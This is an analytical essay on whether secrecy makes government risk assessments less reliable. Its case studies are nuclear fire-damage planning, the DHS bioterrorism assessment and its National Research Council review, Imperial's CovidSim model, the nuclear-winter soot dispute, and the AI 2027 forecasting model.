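A nuclear weapon destroys buildings mainly with its blast wave, which knocks them down, and its flash of heat, which sets them alight. Over a city, many small fires can merge into one mass fire, or firestorm. Eden (2004), a researcher at Stanford University, found in *Whole World on Fire* that US war planners counted only the blast for more than half a century, even though fire had devastated Hiroshima and Nagasaki. Eden concluded that the government had underestimated the damage its weapons would do and had built far more warheads than its own war plans needed.

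Leaving out fire could cause a large error because the area destroyed grows with the square of the distance. Eden wrote that mass fire would reach two to five times farther than blast damage, according to *Lynn Eden's book offers hot lessons from Cold War*, a summary from her institute, FSI. If planners want to destroy 100 square kilometres and the blast from one weapon covers 12.5, they need eight weapons, ignoring overlaps. If fire reaches twice as far as the blast, each weapon destroys 50 square kilometres and they need only two. Leaving out fire would also make an official estimate of deaths from a nuclear war too low, even before counting the smoke's effect on the climate.

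Eden argues that the military left out fire for organisational reasons. It had put its money and expertise into predicting blast and became good at it, which made fire look too uncertain to include. A scientist who had spent decades studying nuclear blast largely supported this explanation in a letter to Physics Today. The scientist wrote that the official surveys of Hiroshima and Nagasaki had set out to measure blast, and that some of their authors complained that fire damage got in the way. Eden acknowledged that experts outside the military reinforced this focus on blast. Planners nearly included fire in the early 1990s.

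The physicist Peter Zimmerman disputed much of this in a review of *Whole World on Fire* (Zimmerman 2005). He accused Eden of alleging a conspiracy where he saw only inertia and overworked people making decisions in great secrecy. He pointed out that nobody had reliable methods for calculating mass fires until the 1980s, which is a fair defence of the early planners but a weak one for those who came later. Zimmerman and Eden agree more about the causes than the review suggests, since Eden also blames routine and expertise.

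They disagree more seriously about the physics. Zimmerman argued that Eden's main example, a 100-kiloton bomb exploding at ground level at the Pentagon, exaggerates the importance of fire, because a competent planner would explode it higher to increase the blast. But another review, Atomic Archive's *Whole World on Fire* (2005), describes the example as a 300-kiloton weapon detonated over the Pentagon. If so, the objection is much weaker. Zimmerman also held that blast had destroyed a far larger area of Hiroshima than fire had, whereas the blast specialist cited in his letter a recent review that confirmed the prevalence of fire damage. The size of Eden's correction is so far open to dispute, but even Zimmerman agreed that the largest weapons are mainly useful for starting fires.

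Secrecy alone does not explain why planners left fire out of their damage calculations. The physicist Hans Bethe compared the effects of small and very large nuclear weapons, with maps, in *Scientific American* in 1950, so the basic point was public early on. Civilian experts who knew about fire also neglected it. But secrecy did narrow the group of people who could see exactly how the planners calculated damage and press them to change it. An outsider could show that fires mattered, but could not rerun a war plan with fire included and show how many warheads the country could do without.

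### The case for secrecy

An estimate can reveal how a government obtained its evidence. Suppose officials raise their estimate of the yearly chance of an attack by one group from 2 to 20 per cent in the week after five of its members meet in private. If the group learns of the new figure, it can guess that one of the five is an informer or that somebody was listening. The group may kill the informer, and the government would then lose its best source of warning about the next attack. Outsiders can't easily judge this danger because they don't know which sources each estimate relies on.

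This is a strong argument for withholding some data and parameters, but it applies only to threats from people. Publishing an estimate of how often supervolcanoes erupt would not put an informer at risk. Britain's wide probability bands also reduce the problem for human threats, because a rise from 6 to 20 per cent would not change the published score. However, the public would not learn that the risk had more than tripled.

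A detailed risk assessment may also show attackers what to target. To estimate the chance that a cyberattack cuts off a city's water, analysts need to know which control systems are out of date and how long the reserves would last. Without a published assessment, criminals or a hostile state would have to spend time and risk detection to find this out. Replacing the systems may take years, so attackers could use the published details long before defenders have fixed the weaknesses.

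Governments can still publish much of their risk assessments. The 2026 register includes a cyberattack on water infrastructure, and a hospital can use that scenario to plan for a week without water without knowing which pumping stations are vulnerable. In nuclear planning, the same argument justifies keeping secret the targets and the damage expected at each, because an adversary could move or strengthen whatever the plan would fail to destroy. It does not justify hiding the general fact that large weapons cause fires. A method for calculating fire damage falls somewhere in between, because an adversary might use it to choose its own targets.

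Officials may also write more frankly when they expect few readers. An analyst who expects newspaper coverage may soften a warning that an ally could start a war, or that the government's stockpile of medicines is useless. Open institutions use some secrecy for a similar reason. The National Academies, which advise the US government on science, publish their finished reports but keep drafts and reviewers' comments confidential to protect the integrity of the process.

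How much secrecy increases frankness is difficult to test, because only cleared readers could compare the private assessment with the public one. In Eden's case, nuclear planners could speak freely among themselves for decades and their method still left out fire, which suggests that secrecy does not increase frankness enough. Candour is also a weak legal basis for classification in the United States, where officials cannot lawfully classify information to prevent embarrassment.

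The last argument for secrecy is that it gives government analysts better data. Foreign agencies share intelligence, and companies report security failures, on the understanding that neither will become public. An assessment that uses this material could be more accurate than anything an outsider could build, and a university researcher who disagrees with it may know less. This argument is especially important for engineered pathogens, where RAND found little open evidence, and it is part of the justification for the classified US assessment of bioterrorism.

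Governments have better data, but they may not have used it to assess the overall risk. Congress ordered an independent review of how the government assesses nuclear risks, and the review committee met at the Pentagon and at US Strategic Command, which is responsible for nuclear forces. Its members included university scholars, a retired admiral and Henry Willis, the lead author of RAND's assessment. The National Academies' *Risk Analysis Methods for Nuclear War and Nuclear Terrorism* (2024) found many studies of narrow questions, such as particular threats or budgets, but few of the overall risk of nuclear war or nuclear terrorism.

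To assess the risk of nuclear war, officials often relied on leaders' judgement, informed by intelligence. A National Academies committee saw a serious gap in this approach because US intelligence agencies, for reasons of oversight, do not analyse how an adversary's decisions interact with American plans, and do not typically assess American vulnerabilities. Yet the chance of nuclear war depends heavily on how each side reacts to the other. If country A moves its missiles because country B has put its bombers on alert, an analyst who studies only A will miss part of the cause. According to the committee, the government could not analyse these interactions across its whole deterrence strategy. Some officials wanted analyses from outside the Defense Department to cover more of the ways a war could start.

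The public can read these conclusions but not the full report, which contains controlled unclassified information (CUI). An abridged version came out in 2023, and a longer version in 2024 included text that the first had left out. The committee's findings suggest that the government has a great deal of secret information but may have no secret estimate of the chance of nuclear war that is better than outsiders' estimates.

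### The Moynihan Commission and excessive secrecy

Officials can have good reasons for some secrets and still keep too many. In the 1990s, Congress created a commission, chaired by Senator Daniel Patrick Moynihan, to examine the government's whole secrecy system. Its unanimous 1997 report concluded that the government classified far too much and kept it secret for too long. The commission described secrecy as a form of regulation, but one whose extent and content citizens cannot know.

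Excessive secrecy also causes problems inside government. The commission warned that it leaves policymakers poorly informed and makes important secrets harder to protect, because people who see trivial information marked "secret" stop taking the label seriously. Even someone who cares only about protecting informers and weak points therefore has a reason to want less classification.

Officials classify too much partly because releasing something harmful could end their careers, while classifying something harmless rarely hurts them. The commission recommended a law to govern classification, under which most information would become public after ten years unless an agency showed a continuing need to protect it. It also wanted officials to weigh the possible damage from disclosure against the cost of protecting the information and the public benefit of releasing it.

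The executive order now in force does not require officials to weigh the benefit of disclosure when they first classify something. For a risk assessment, that benefit includes the chance that outside readers will find errors. An official who classifies a method for predicting nuclear damage has to describe the harm that its release could do, but does not have to estimate how many unnecessary warheads the country might build if the method is wrong.

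## Could outside experts check the US bioterrorism risk assessment?

In 2004 a presidential directive required the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) to assess the threat from biological weapons every two years, to guide spending on research and preparedness. DHS sent its first Bioterrorism Risk Assessment, which was classified, to the White House on 31 January 2006. *The U.S. Threat Assessment Process and Oversight for Biological Research at NBACC* (Okutani, 2007) reports that the research contractor Battelle completed the assessment in nine months, and that it was a first attempt to apply probabilistic risk assessment to bioterrorism.

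The department then asked the National Research Council, which carried out studies for the National Academies, to review the method. The Council's committee, which could read the classified report, published its findings in *Department of Homeland Security Bioterrorism Risk Assessment* (2008), and the department wrote a long rebuttal. Both documents are public, so outsiders can follow much of the argument even though they can't see the model.

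### How the assessment worked

The assessment ranked 28 biological agents by the number of deaths terrorists could be expected to cause with each. Its core was an event tree with 17 stages. Attackers made the decisions at 12 stages, and the authorities had a chance to detect or stop the attack at the other five. Each stage had between 2 and 28 possible outcomes, and each path through the tree was a scenario.

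The National Research Council explained that each agent's tree could in theory have up to 350 million paths, which required at least 5,448 separate probabilities. Many paths ended early because the attack failed. The trees that the department reported ranged from 1,184 to 192,928 scenarios.

Experts gave a best estimate of each outcome's probability, and sometimes a range. The analysts turned these answers into distributions. For each agent, a computer drew 500 complete sets of probabilities from these distributions and calculated the tree for each set. Separate models estimated how many people would die in each scenario.

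The assessment calculated each agent's risk by multiplying the probability of each scenario by the number of deaths, then adding up the results. Assuming that attackers used the agent, a typical scenario had a probability of around one in 10 billion and might kill tens of thousands of people. A scenario with that probability and 30,000 deaths adds 0.000003 expected deaths to the agent's total.

The analysts then weighted each agent by the chance that attackers would choose it. These judgements strongly influenced the ranking, since three of the 28 agents together received about 80 per cent of the probability. The committee noted that readers could not learn this from the assessment's executive summary.

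The main result was a chart with a vertical line for each agent, showing its average risk and the 5th and 95th percentiles.

### What the reviewers found

The committee first met in August 2006, and its interim report that November called the method "adequate but incomplete". In the much harsher final report, the National Research Council advised the government not to base decisions on the assessment until the department had corrected the faults in it.

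The committee said it had received the full classified report only after finishing its own interim report. DHS (2008) disputed this in its reply to a draft of the review, citing security records that showed it had sent copies to the committee's chair and one other member on 16 October 2006. Both accounts could be roughly right, since those copies went to only two members.

The committee had the classified report, and the original documentation included about 1,800 pages of electronic appendices. But the committee could not find a complete mathematical model, meaning a statement of how each input is used to produce each output. The department wrote one after the committee asked for it.

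The committee also found a mistake in the formula for repeated attacks. Suppose a group has carried out one successful attack and keeps attacking until the authorities stop it. If each further attempt has the same chance *p* of succeeding, the expected number of successful attacks is 1/(1 − *p*). The classified report gave a different formula, and the department later supplied another that was also wrong.

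| Formula | Where it appeared | Expected attacks if *p* is 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 1/(1 − *p*) | The committee's correction | 10 |
| 1 + *p*/(1 + *p*)² | The classified report | 1.25 |
| 1 + *p*/(1 − *p*)² | A later briefing for the committee | 91 |

The committee set *p* to 1 to show that the first version of the formula was wrong. The attacks would then never stop, so the answer should be infinite, but this version gives 1.25.

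In an attachment to its reply, DHS (2008) wrote that the formula in the report was a misprint, but conceded that its calculations had used the other incorrect formula. The committee had used the value of 0.9 only as an illustration. With the probabilities in the actual assessment, the mistake overstated the absolute risk by a factor of about 1.7 to 2.1. The department argued that this did not matter, because the overstatement was the same for every agent and cancelled out when the analysts divided each result by the total.

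The department's defence is largely correct. The error cancels exactly only if every agent has the same mix of scenarios, but even if the mix varied, one agent could move relative to another by only about a quarter, which would hardly show on the chart's logarithmic scale. Judging by this error alone, the committee's statement that mistakes had "corrupted results" therefore seems too strong as a description of the ranking. But the defence also means that the way the department presented its results hid an approximate doubling of the estimated risk.

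The department regarded the other alleged errors as misunderstandings. One concerned stages with three or more outcomes, whose probabilities must add up to one. The department explained that it had broken each stage into a series of two-way choices, which guarantees the right total. Another concerned Latin hypercube sampling, a technique that spreads random draws evenly so that fewer are needed. The department argued that the technique had not biased its estimates, but acknowledged that it had not checked whether 500 draws were enough for it to help.

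The committee also recommended replacing the experts' probability ranges with averages, which would make the model simpler and faster without changing the expected number of deaths. If an attack would kill 1,000 people and its probability is equally likely to be 10 or 30 per cent, the expected number of deaths is 200, the same as if the probability were 20 per cent. The department replied that officials needed to see the uncertainty to tell which agents really differed in risk and which were too close to separate. The committee was right about the average, but the department had the better argument, because an official who sees only "200" does not learn that the expected number might be 100 or 300.

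### What normalisation hid

The analysts normalised the results before presenting them, dividing each agent's risk by the total for all 28 agents. The averages then added up to 1. The report did not give the total, so readers could not convert the shares back into deaths.

Two invented cases with only two agents show what this conceals.

| | Expected deaths, case 1 | Expected deaths, case 2 | Normalised risk in both cases |
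|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 1,000 | 10 | 0.99 |
| Agent B | 10 | 0.1 | 0.01 |

A $1 billion drug that halved the deaths from agent A would prevent 500 expected deaths in the first case, at $2 million each, and five in the second, at $200 million each. Most people would probably buy the drug in the first case and look for a better use of the money in the second, but an official who sees only 0.99 and 0.01 cannot tell which case applies.

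Normalised results also can't show whether the country is getting safer. In a hypothetical example from the National Research Council, cheap detectors, public education and quarantine together cut the expected harm from every agent to a third of its previous level, but all the numbers on the chart stay the same.

They also cannot show how bioterrorism compares with other dangers. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, a policy organisation in Washington, called the department's process a significant computational advance but similarly complained that it did not indicate how worried the country should be about bioterrorism compared with other forms of terrorism or natural disease.

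Secrecy does not explain why the analysts left out the total, because the normalised results were classified and the original figures would have been too. The committee guessed that somebody had wanted to soften stark numbers. The department said the reason was that absolute estimates of bioterrorism risk are very uncertain. This is a reasonable concern, because experts often find it easier to judge which of two kinds of attack is more likely than to estimate the probability of either.

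DHS also replied that it had explained the calculation in the classified report and in a briefing. The White House official who received the assessment had told the committee that relative rankings were useful, and removing the normalisation would take only "a 'push of a button'". But readers who know that each figure is a share of the total still don't know the total. The committee had asked only for some sense of the figures' magnitude, not for precise values. If that was easy to provide, DHS could have included it with a warning about the uncertainty.

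The department found it inconsistent that one committee member, Stephen Pollock, had helped its contractor to develop a better measure of relative risk. Pollock's help was not an endorsement, because in the emails included in the DHS attachments he recommended a way to calculate relative results but said that whether it was advisable to use them was "another issue".

The importance of normalisation depends on how officials use the results. A ranking may be enough to decide which agent to study first. But a department spokeswoman told Fox News that several agencies had also used the assessment to help decide which drugs to buy for the national stockpile. A ranking could help them choose which drug to buy first, but not judge whether any drug was worth its price.

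### The dispute over intelligent adversaries

In the assessment, experts estimated in advance how likely terrorists were to make each choice, much as engineers estimate the probability that a pump will fail. The committee's most fundamental objection was that terrorists, unlike pumps, are intelligent adversaries who watch what defenders do and adapt.

Suppose attackers are equally likely to use agent A or agent B, and either would kill 100 people. A new vaccine reduces the deaths from A to 10. If the probabilities stay fixed, expected deaths per attack fall from 100 to 55, so the vaccine appears to save 45 lives. But if the attackers learn about the vaccine and switch to B, the vaccine saves nobody. Similarly, if scientists discover that an agent is far deadlier than they had thought, the chance that attackers choose it stays the same in the event tree until someone asks the experts again.

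The committee wanted the analysis to calculate the probability of each choice, and it described three ways to do this. The first is a decision model in which attackers pick whatever best serves their aims. In the second, the defender invests, the attacker responds, and the defender then reacts with whatever those investments have made available. The third uses game theory, the mathematics of choices that depend on what others choose.

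Five committee members restated the case in a journal article, *Scientists Urge DHS to Improve Bioterrorism Risk Assessment* (Parnell, Borio and colleagues, 2008). They argued that a similar model, used before the attacks of 11 September 2001, would have made those attacks look insignificant, because experts would have given small probabilities to the choice of target and the choice of weapon, and multiplying these by the deaths would have produced a tiny number. This argument is weaker than the objection that the probabilities do not change with the country's defences. Any one detailed plot is improbable, even when an attack of some kind is likely, but an event tree adds up the risk from all the plots it contains.

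DHS answered that intelligence analysts had already considered terrorists' aims and the likely consequences when they gave their probabilities. It complained that the review did not mention Pollock's argument, made at a meeting in February 2007, that analysts could do this. An expert can take an attacker's cunning into account when estimating a probability, but the committee doubted that anyone could do so reliably in a process with so many stages, and it saw no evidence that the experts had analysed the whole decision.

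The department also criticised the proposed replacements for assuming that attackers know which choices would kill the most people, although the US government itself could not always predict this after a decade of work. A realistic model would need to include what terrorists believe would happen, which is even harder to learn than what they are doing. Without that information, the department argued, the analysis would become worst-case planning. The committee accepted that its approach would give a conservative estimate, one that tends to overstate the risk.

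As further support, the department cited a simpler analysis, run alongside the event tree, that scored the agents on several criteria. That analysis matched 75 to 80 per cent of the event tree's prioritisation results, and the committee had discussed it in only three sentences. The agreement suggests that the ranking did not depend entirely on the event tree, but it is less reassuring if both methods relied on the same experts or data.

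Finally, the department commissioned two risk analysts, Barry Ezell and Detlof von Winterfeldt, to review the literature and poll other specialists. They consulted seven, including RAND's Henry Willis. Five agreed that probabilistic risk assessment and event trees are useful for analysing terrorism. The other two, Vicki Bier and Yacov Haimes, had reservations about relying on these methods alone, but wanted to add other approaches rather than abandon probabilities.

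The poll is good evidence that the department had chosen a respectable method. It provides little evidence about whether the department had used the method well, because the specialists were not necessarily familiar with the assessment itself, according to the poll summary in the DHS attachments.

Ezell and von Winterfeldt also conceded that analysts must reassess the probabilities whenever the country introduces a new defence, which put them close to the committee on this point. Fixed probabilities can be adequate for ranking current threats if the experts have thought carefully about what attackers want, but they are a poor basis for choosing between defences, because each defence may change what attackers do. The government wanted the assessment for both purposes. The published review recommended exploring the alternative models "in addition to using event trees", so the two sides were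 closer than either document's wording suggests.

### Who could check the reviewers?

The sharpest factual dispute was over the model of how disease spreads, which the committee considered too complex for the available data. DHS replied that the committee had examined the wrong model, one the department had presented in February 2007 as a plan for its 2008 assessment. The 2006 assessment had used that type of model only for the six contagious agents and a different one for the other 22.

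The department also traced passages in the draft to an email from Marc Lipsitch, a Harvard professor who had attended part of that presentation as a guest. Lipsitch had written that he had only "an hour's exposure" to the work. The published review kept the recommendation to simplify the model.

A reader without clearance can settle only part of this dispute. The department released unclassified slides about the 2006 model but kept its full documentation in the classified report. It also pointed out that the review's own peer reviewers could not read the classified assessment, so they could judge only the committee's description of it. This is a fair criticism, although the government's own secrecy caused the problem. Hardly anyone could check what the few outsiders with access had concluded about the department's work.

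The review was also slow, taking two years. The committee's chair, Gregory Parnell, said that holding five meetings took a year, an internal review by ten people took six months, and the department's own review took another six. According to Fox News, the department paid $450,000 for the committee's work, out of a programme budget of $4.9 million for 2006.

The committee finished its deliberations in May 2007, but its report came out in September 2008. By then the department had produced a new assessment, which the committee had not reviewed. Parnell and colleagues said that none of the changes would have altered their conclusions. Still, if the government updates its assessment every two years, a two-year review will always be about one version behind.

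### Which faults came from secrecy?

Most of the faults the committee identified could occur in an open model. The wrong formula was an ordinary mistake, but secrecy helped it go unnoticed. It had been in the report for about eight months when the committee queried it, and the check that exposed it requires only school algebra. An attacker could learn nothing useful from the formula, as the government must have accepted when it let the Council publish it. If the department had published the equations from the start, any interested reader could have found the error.

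Open work is often incompletely documented too, including SaferAI's cyber risk models, but outsiders could see what was missing from those models and ask for it. The bioterrorism assessment went to the White House without a complete mathematical model, and few people outside the project could object.

Normalising the results was a choice about presentation that the assessment's government readers apparently wanted. SaferAI also reports its results mainly as multiples of a baseline. Readers of a fully open model can recover the absolute figures by running the code, but the department's readers, even if they had clearance, needed somebody to give them the missing total.

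The assessment's treatment of attackers was a modelling decision with no particular connection to secrecy. Open models make similar simplifications. SaferAI's models, for example, assume that defenders do not adapt. Publication would have let more specialists join the debate, but the poll suggests that they would not all have sided with the committee.

Secrecy may have had more effect on which experts were consulted. The National Research Council found that most of those consulted for the 2006 assessment worked for Battelle, the contractor that had built it. Clearance rules limit who can take part, although a nine-month schedule could have had the same effect. Open projects such as SaferAI's also struggle to recruit specialists.

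### What happened to the assessment

The department kept the assessment and revised it. In 2010, the National Academies reviewed the department's risk analysis more broadly and again urged careful documentation, transparency and independent outside peer review.

Two years later the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined whether anyone was using the results. *Chemical, Biological, Radiological, and Nuclear Risk Assessments* (2012), the public version of a classified GAO report, found that the department had spent at least $70 million since 2004 on more than 20 assessments of these threats. Only two of 12 plans for responding to such attacks drew directly on the assessments. Officials said the assessments had indirectly informed another seven, but had no documents to show how. They had not used the assessments for the remaining three plans,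 and for two of these they told GAO they had not known the assessments existed.

GAO recommended written rules on when officials should use the assessments. The department agreed, but in 2016 it put the work on hold indefinitely, and GAO closed the recommendation as not implemented. By then the department was trying to estimate how much each of 102 programmes could reduce the risk of terrorism with these weapons. Officials could not have answered a similar question from the normalised results of 2006.

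Full bioterrorism assessments followed in 2008, 2010 and 2017, according to GAO's *Biodefense* (2017). Managers had told the team to address the Council's criticisms before producing another full version after 2010, which helps explain the seven-year gap. The 2017 edition covered 37 agents and added models of how adversaries make decisions. It still included more than 5 billion scenarios, although the Council had asked for less detail. Only 15 experts answered the survey used for its inputs, and programme officials wanted more to take part.

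Officials told GAO that they had acted on 12 of the Council's 13 recommendations. The exception was the proposal to drop the ranges around the experts' probabilities, which the department had opposed from the beginning. To improve transparency, they said they had published reports on the models and methods and put information on a secure website. GAO did not independently assess whether the changes met the recommendations.

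## Does publishing a model make its results more reliable?

Publishing the equations behind the US bioterrorism assessment might have exposed its wrong formula sooner, but only if someone competent had read them. Public arguments over a pandemic model, the climate effects of nuclear war and a forecast of AI progress give some idea of what outsiders find when they can examine a model, and how long they take.

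### The pandemic model behind Britain's lockdown

On 16 March 2020, Neil Ferguson's group at Imperial College London released Report 9, a paper on how Covid-19 would spread under different policies. Report 9 projected that up to half a million people in Britain could die with no measures in place. The University of Cambridge noted that commentators treated this projection as one of the main reasons for the lockdown that soon followed.

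The projections came from CovidSim, a program that simulates individuals who live in households, go to work or school and infect each other. Ferguson's group had adapted it from an earlier influenza model. Anyone could read Report 9, but the group did not publish the code at first, so outsiders could not rerun the projections or change their assumptions.

Imperial released a tidied version of the code in April. Critics, some of them opponents of the lockdown, called it messy and badly documented. Their most damaging charge was that the program could give different results when run twice with identical settings.

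CovidSim uses random numbers to decide, for example, whether an infected person passes the virus to a colleague. A computer generates these numbers from a starting value called a seed, so two runs with the same seed should produce exactly the same epidemic. Programmers call such a program deterministic. Some programs are not deterministic because several processors share the work and finish in a different order each time.

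The defect made the code harder to test. A programmer who changed one line and saw the projected deaths rise by 2 per cent could not tell whether the change or chance had caused the rise. But the defect gave little reason to doubt the projection. An error of 5 per cent in a figure of 500,000 deaths would put the true projection between 475,000 and 525,000, and no government would have chosen a different policy over that difference.

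In June, Stephen Eglen, a computational neuroscientist at Cambridge, tested whether he could reproduce the results. He had co-founded Codecheck, a project whose reviewers run the code behind scientific papers. Imperial College London's *Codecheck confirms reproducibility of COVID-19 model results* reports that his output was identical to the files Ferguson had produced with the same code. The numbers differed slightly from those in the published Report 9, mostly by less than 5 per cent.

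The results differed because the programmers had made the code deterministic, the population data had changed a little, and Eglen averaged ten runs, whereas Report 9 had used only one. Using a single run was a weakness in the original work, since one run may be unrepresentative, but the small differences suggest that it did little harm.

Eglen had tested the rewritten program. A separate team of computational scientists from Amsterdam, London and Poznań later ran the original, unpublished version and reproduced Report 9's projections exactly, but only on Microsoft's Azure cloud service. They could not get the same results on a Linux machine.

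John Carmack, a video game developer who had spent a few weeks helping to clean up the code, found it in better shape than much modern software. According to Imperial College London, Carmack said the bugs were mostly in parts of the program that the simulations did not use. None of this showed that the model was valid, and the University of Cambridge pointed out that Eglen did not review the epidemiology.

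### Nineteen parameters out of 940

The inputs were the more serious weakness. The team from Amsterdam, London and Poznań did most of its work on the open version of CovidSim and published the results in February 2021. It counted 940 parameters, many of which, such as those for vaccination, did not affect the Covid-19 simulations. With advice from Imperial, the team tested 60 and narrowed them to the 19 that most affected projected deaths.

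They gave each of the 19 inputs a plausible range instead of a single value and ran the program with different combinations of values, 3,000 times for each of two scenarios. In the scenario with stricter controls, the inputs varied by about 20 per cent around their averages, but the projected deaths varied by about 61 per cent, roughly three times as much. In the looser scenario, the projected deaths varied twice as much as the inputs.

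Three parameters accounted for about half of the variation in deaths in the first scenario and two-thirds in the second: how long people take to become infectious after catching the virus, how much social distancing reduces contacts, and how long people with symptoms take to isolate. In early 2020 nobody knew these values precisely, and two of the three depended on how people would behave.

Report 9 had projected 8,700 deaths for the stricter scenario. The average across the new runs was almost twice that, and a few combinations of inputs led to five or six times as many. A minister who saw only the single figure would not have known about this range.

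Even the wider range did not match what happened. In the stricter scenario the model projected far fewer deaths than Britain recorded, and in both scenarios the simulated epidemic started too slowly, probably because the virus had arrived earlier than Imperial assumed. The comparison is a little unfair, since Report 9 did not claim that its settings would match deaths in the coming months. The new study gave no reason to doubt Report 9's main advice, which was to combine several measures, or its warning that doing nothing would be disastrous.

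Outsiders could do this study because Imperial had released the code. The study was much more informative than the argument about messy programming, but it appeared eleven months after the projections had influenced policy. Publication allowed people to learn later how uncertain the March figures had been, but it did not make those figures more reliable. If Imperial had released the influenza version of the code when it published the method in 2005 and 2006, somebody could have done much of this work before the pandemic.

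### How much soot reaches the stratosphere?

Burning cities would produce black soot, which absorbs sunlight. Rain washes low-lying soot out of the air within days or weeks, but soot that reaches the stratosphere, above the weather, can stay there for years, cooling the Earth's surface and damaging harvests around the world. Scientists in the 1980s named the extreme version of this "nuclear winter".

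Alan Robock of Rutgers University, Owen Toon of the University of Colorado and their colleagues revived the subject in 2007. They modelled a war in which India and Pakistan explode 100 weapons of 15 kilotons each, and estimated that 5 million tonnes of soot would reach the upper atmosphere and cool the whole planet.

Jon Reisner and colleagues at Los Alamos, a US nuclear weapons laboratory, examined the same war in *Climate Impact of a Regional Nuclear Weapons Exchange* (2018). They simulated the fires as well as the climate. The simulated fires produced about 3.7 million tonnes of soot, not much less than the earlier figure, but the vast majority of it never rose above about 12 kilometres. They found only small effects on the climate and no nuclear winter.

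The Los Alamos team also ran its climate model with 5 million tonnes of soot placed high in the atmosphere, as Robock and Toon had assumed, and got similar cooling. The two groups therefore largely agree about what high-altitude soot would do. They disagree about how much of it there would be, and checking the climate code would not show which figure is right. If only a tenth of the Los Alamos soot rose above the weather, the climate calculation would start with 370,000 tonnes instead of 5 million.

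Robock, Toon and a colleague replied that the district in the Los Alamos simulation contained too little fuel to represent a dense Indian or Pakistani city. They argued that a fire with more fuel would burn more intensely and lift its smoke higher.

Outsiders can check the climate stage more easily than the fire stage. The US National Center for Atmospheric Research publishes the code for a leading climate model, the Community Earth System Model, and scientists anywhere can run it with their own soot estimates. Los Alamos has not publicly released its fire code in the same way. Some information about the fires is also secret. When Congress ordered a review of the subject, the committee needed classified material to evaluate models of the particles that nuclear explosions and fires would emit.

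The fire stage, where the groups disagree and the models are not open, is also harder to model than the stages where they agree, so secrecy alone may not explain the disagreement. The National Academies' review, *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025), found that scientists know little about what in modern cities would burn, how rubble burns compared with standing buildings, or how much soot rain would remove from the smoke. If the Los Alamos code were published, other scientists could try a denser city, but they would still not know what the buildings of Karachi contain.

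Open code can also make a result look better supported than it is, because several groups may download the same model and get the same result. The committee warned that predictions of how the oceans would respond to a nuclear war rely on a single model of the Earth system. If ten teams ran that model and agreed, they would have reproduced its result, but they would need a different model to replicate it.

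The committee did no modelling of its own and did not settle the dispute. It concluded that there had been too little modelling of the subject and too little testing of the models. Uncertainty also accumulates along the chain from explosions to fires, soot, climate, crops and people. The National Academies called it a paradox that policymakers most need answers about human behaviour, where the uncertainty is greatest.

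Its main proposal was a series of model intercomparison projects, in which several groups run their own models on the same inputs and compare the outputs. Climate scientists have run more than 30 of these. If Los Alamos and its critics simulated the same city with the same fuel and wind, they could find out whether their disagreement comes from the inputs or the physics. Neither side would have to publish its code to take part.

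The committee offered four hypothetical wars as starting points, involving 2,000, 400, 150 and one warhead. Many older studies had assumed tens of thousands of powerful warheads, more than countries now have. According to Exchange Monitor's *NNSA and National Academies roll out study on enviro effects*, the committee wanted researchers to concentrate less on extreme cases and more on the range of possible outcomes. That is sensible for most planning, but extreme cases matter most for estimates of global catastrophic risk, so researchers should not drop them altogether.

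### The AI forecast with an infinite curve

*AI 2027* is a scenario, published in April 2025 by the AI Futures Project, in which AI systems automate AI research during 2027 and soon far surpass humans. Almost a million people visited its website within weeks. One early milestone in the scenario is the "superhuman coder", an AI system that can do an AI researcher's job 30 times as fast and as cheaply as a person. The project published the code of a model it used to forecast this milestone.

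The most thorough check came from a computational physicist who writes under the name titotal. *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*, published in June 2025, goes through the roughly 300 lines of code and compares them with the authors' description.

The model starts from measurements by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. METR estimates a system's "time horizon", the length of task it can complete with a given success rate, measured by how long the task takes a person. The *AI 2027* authors used a success rate of 80 per cent and a starting horizon of 15 minutes. In the version that titotal criticised most, the first doubling takes 4.5 months and each later doubling takes 10 per cent less time than the one before. The total time for infinitely many doublings is then

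4.5 + 4.05 + 3.645 + … = 4.5 ÷ (1 − 0.9) = 45 months

The time horizon becomes infinite after 45 months. The starting horizon does not appear in the calculation, so a system that could only do tasks lasting a billionth of a second would reach an infinite horizon on the same day. A Reddit user had earlier run the authors' simulation with a starting horizon of 15 nanoseconds. The most likely date for the superhuman coder was still mid-2026, although the median moved to 2035.

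The authors gave this curve a probability of about 40 per cent. In their defence, they switched to another method once the horizon passed a threshold, so they never used the infinite part. But titotal argued that they had too little evidence for this curve, and that very different curves matched the 11 available measurements. The critique included six, each with a rationale that somebody might find plausible. The dates depend on what time horizon a superhuman coder needs. Nikola Jurkovic, one of the authors, chose 1.5 months, while Eli Lifland, another, chose 10 years.

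| Assumption about the time horizon | Reaches 1.5 months | Reaches 10 years |
|---|---|---|
| Each doubling takes 20 per cent less time | Mid-2026 | Mid-2026 |
| *AI 2027* curve, with AI speeding up research | Mid-2026 | End of 2026 |
| The fast growth of 2024–25 continues | Mid-2027 | Mid-2029 |
| Growth speeds up gradually | Mid-2029 | Mid-2031 |
| METR's long-run trend continues | 2031 | 2035 |
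| Growth soon levels off | Never | Never |

Other problems were visible only to somebody who read the code. The forecasters' preferred method began by estimating when AI systems would match the best humans on RE-Bench, a test of AI research skills. They described fitting a curve to past scores, but the simulation instead used date ranges they had entered themselves, and Jurkovic's most likely date fell outside the range that the curve implied. They had also promoted a graph as though it showed their model's forecast, but they had not used the model to produce it.

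Lifland and Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the project, replied in the comments on the critique. They admitted several mistakes, including the graph, and paid titotal $500. They defended adjusting the RE-Bench dates by judgement but agreed they should have explained it better. They still thought superhuman coders by 2027 were a serious possibility and that their model was the "least bad" available. They first said the criticisms would not significantly change their median forecast, but Lifland later amended this to say the criticisms plausibly could.

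Critics make mistakes too. At first titotal claimed that the write-up left out the RE-Bench dates, then found them in a table and apologised. Because both the model and the critique were public, readers could correct either.

### What the revisions did to the forecast

Lifland had already released a revised version of the model, with median dates of 2029 and 2030, when titotal's critique appeared. That December the AI Futures Project replaced the model with its *AI Futures Model* (2025), which put full automation of coding about three to five years later than the original had. The main change was a lower estimate of how much AI would speed up research before it could do all the coding. The date still depended heavily on the rate at which successive doublings get easier. When one reader set the new version so that doublings did not get easier at all, the date moved to 2042.

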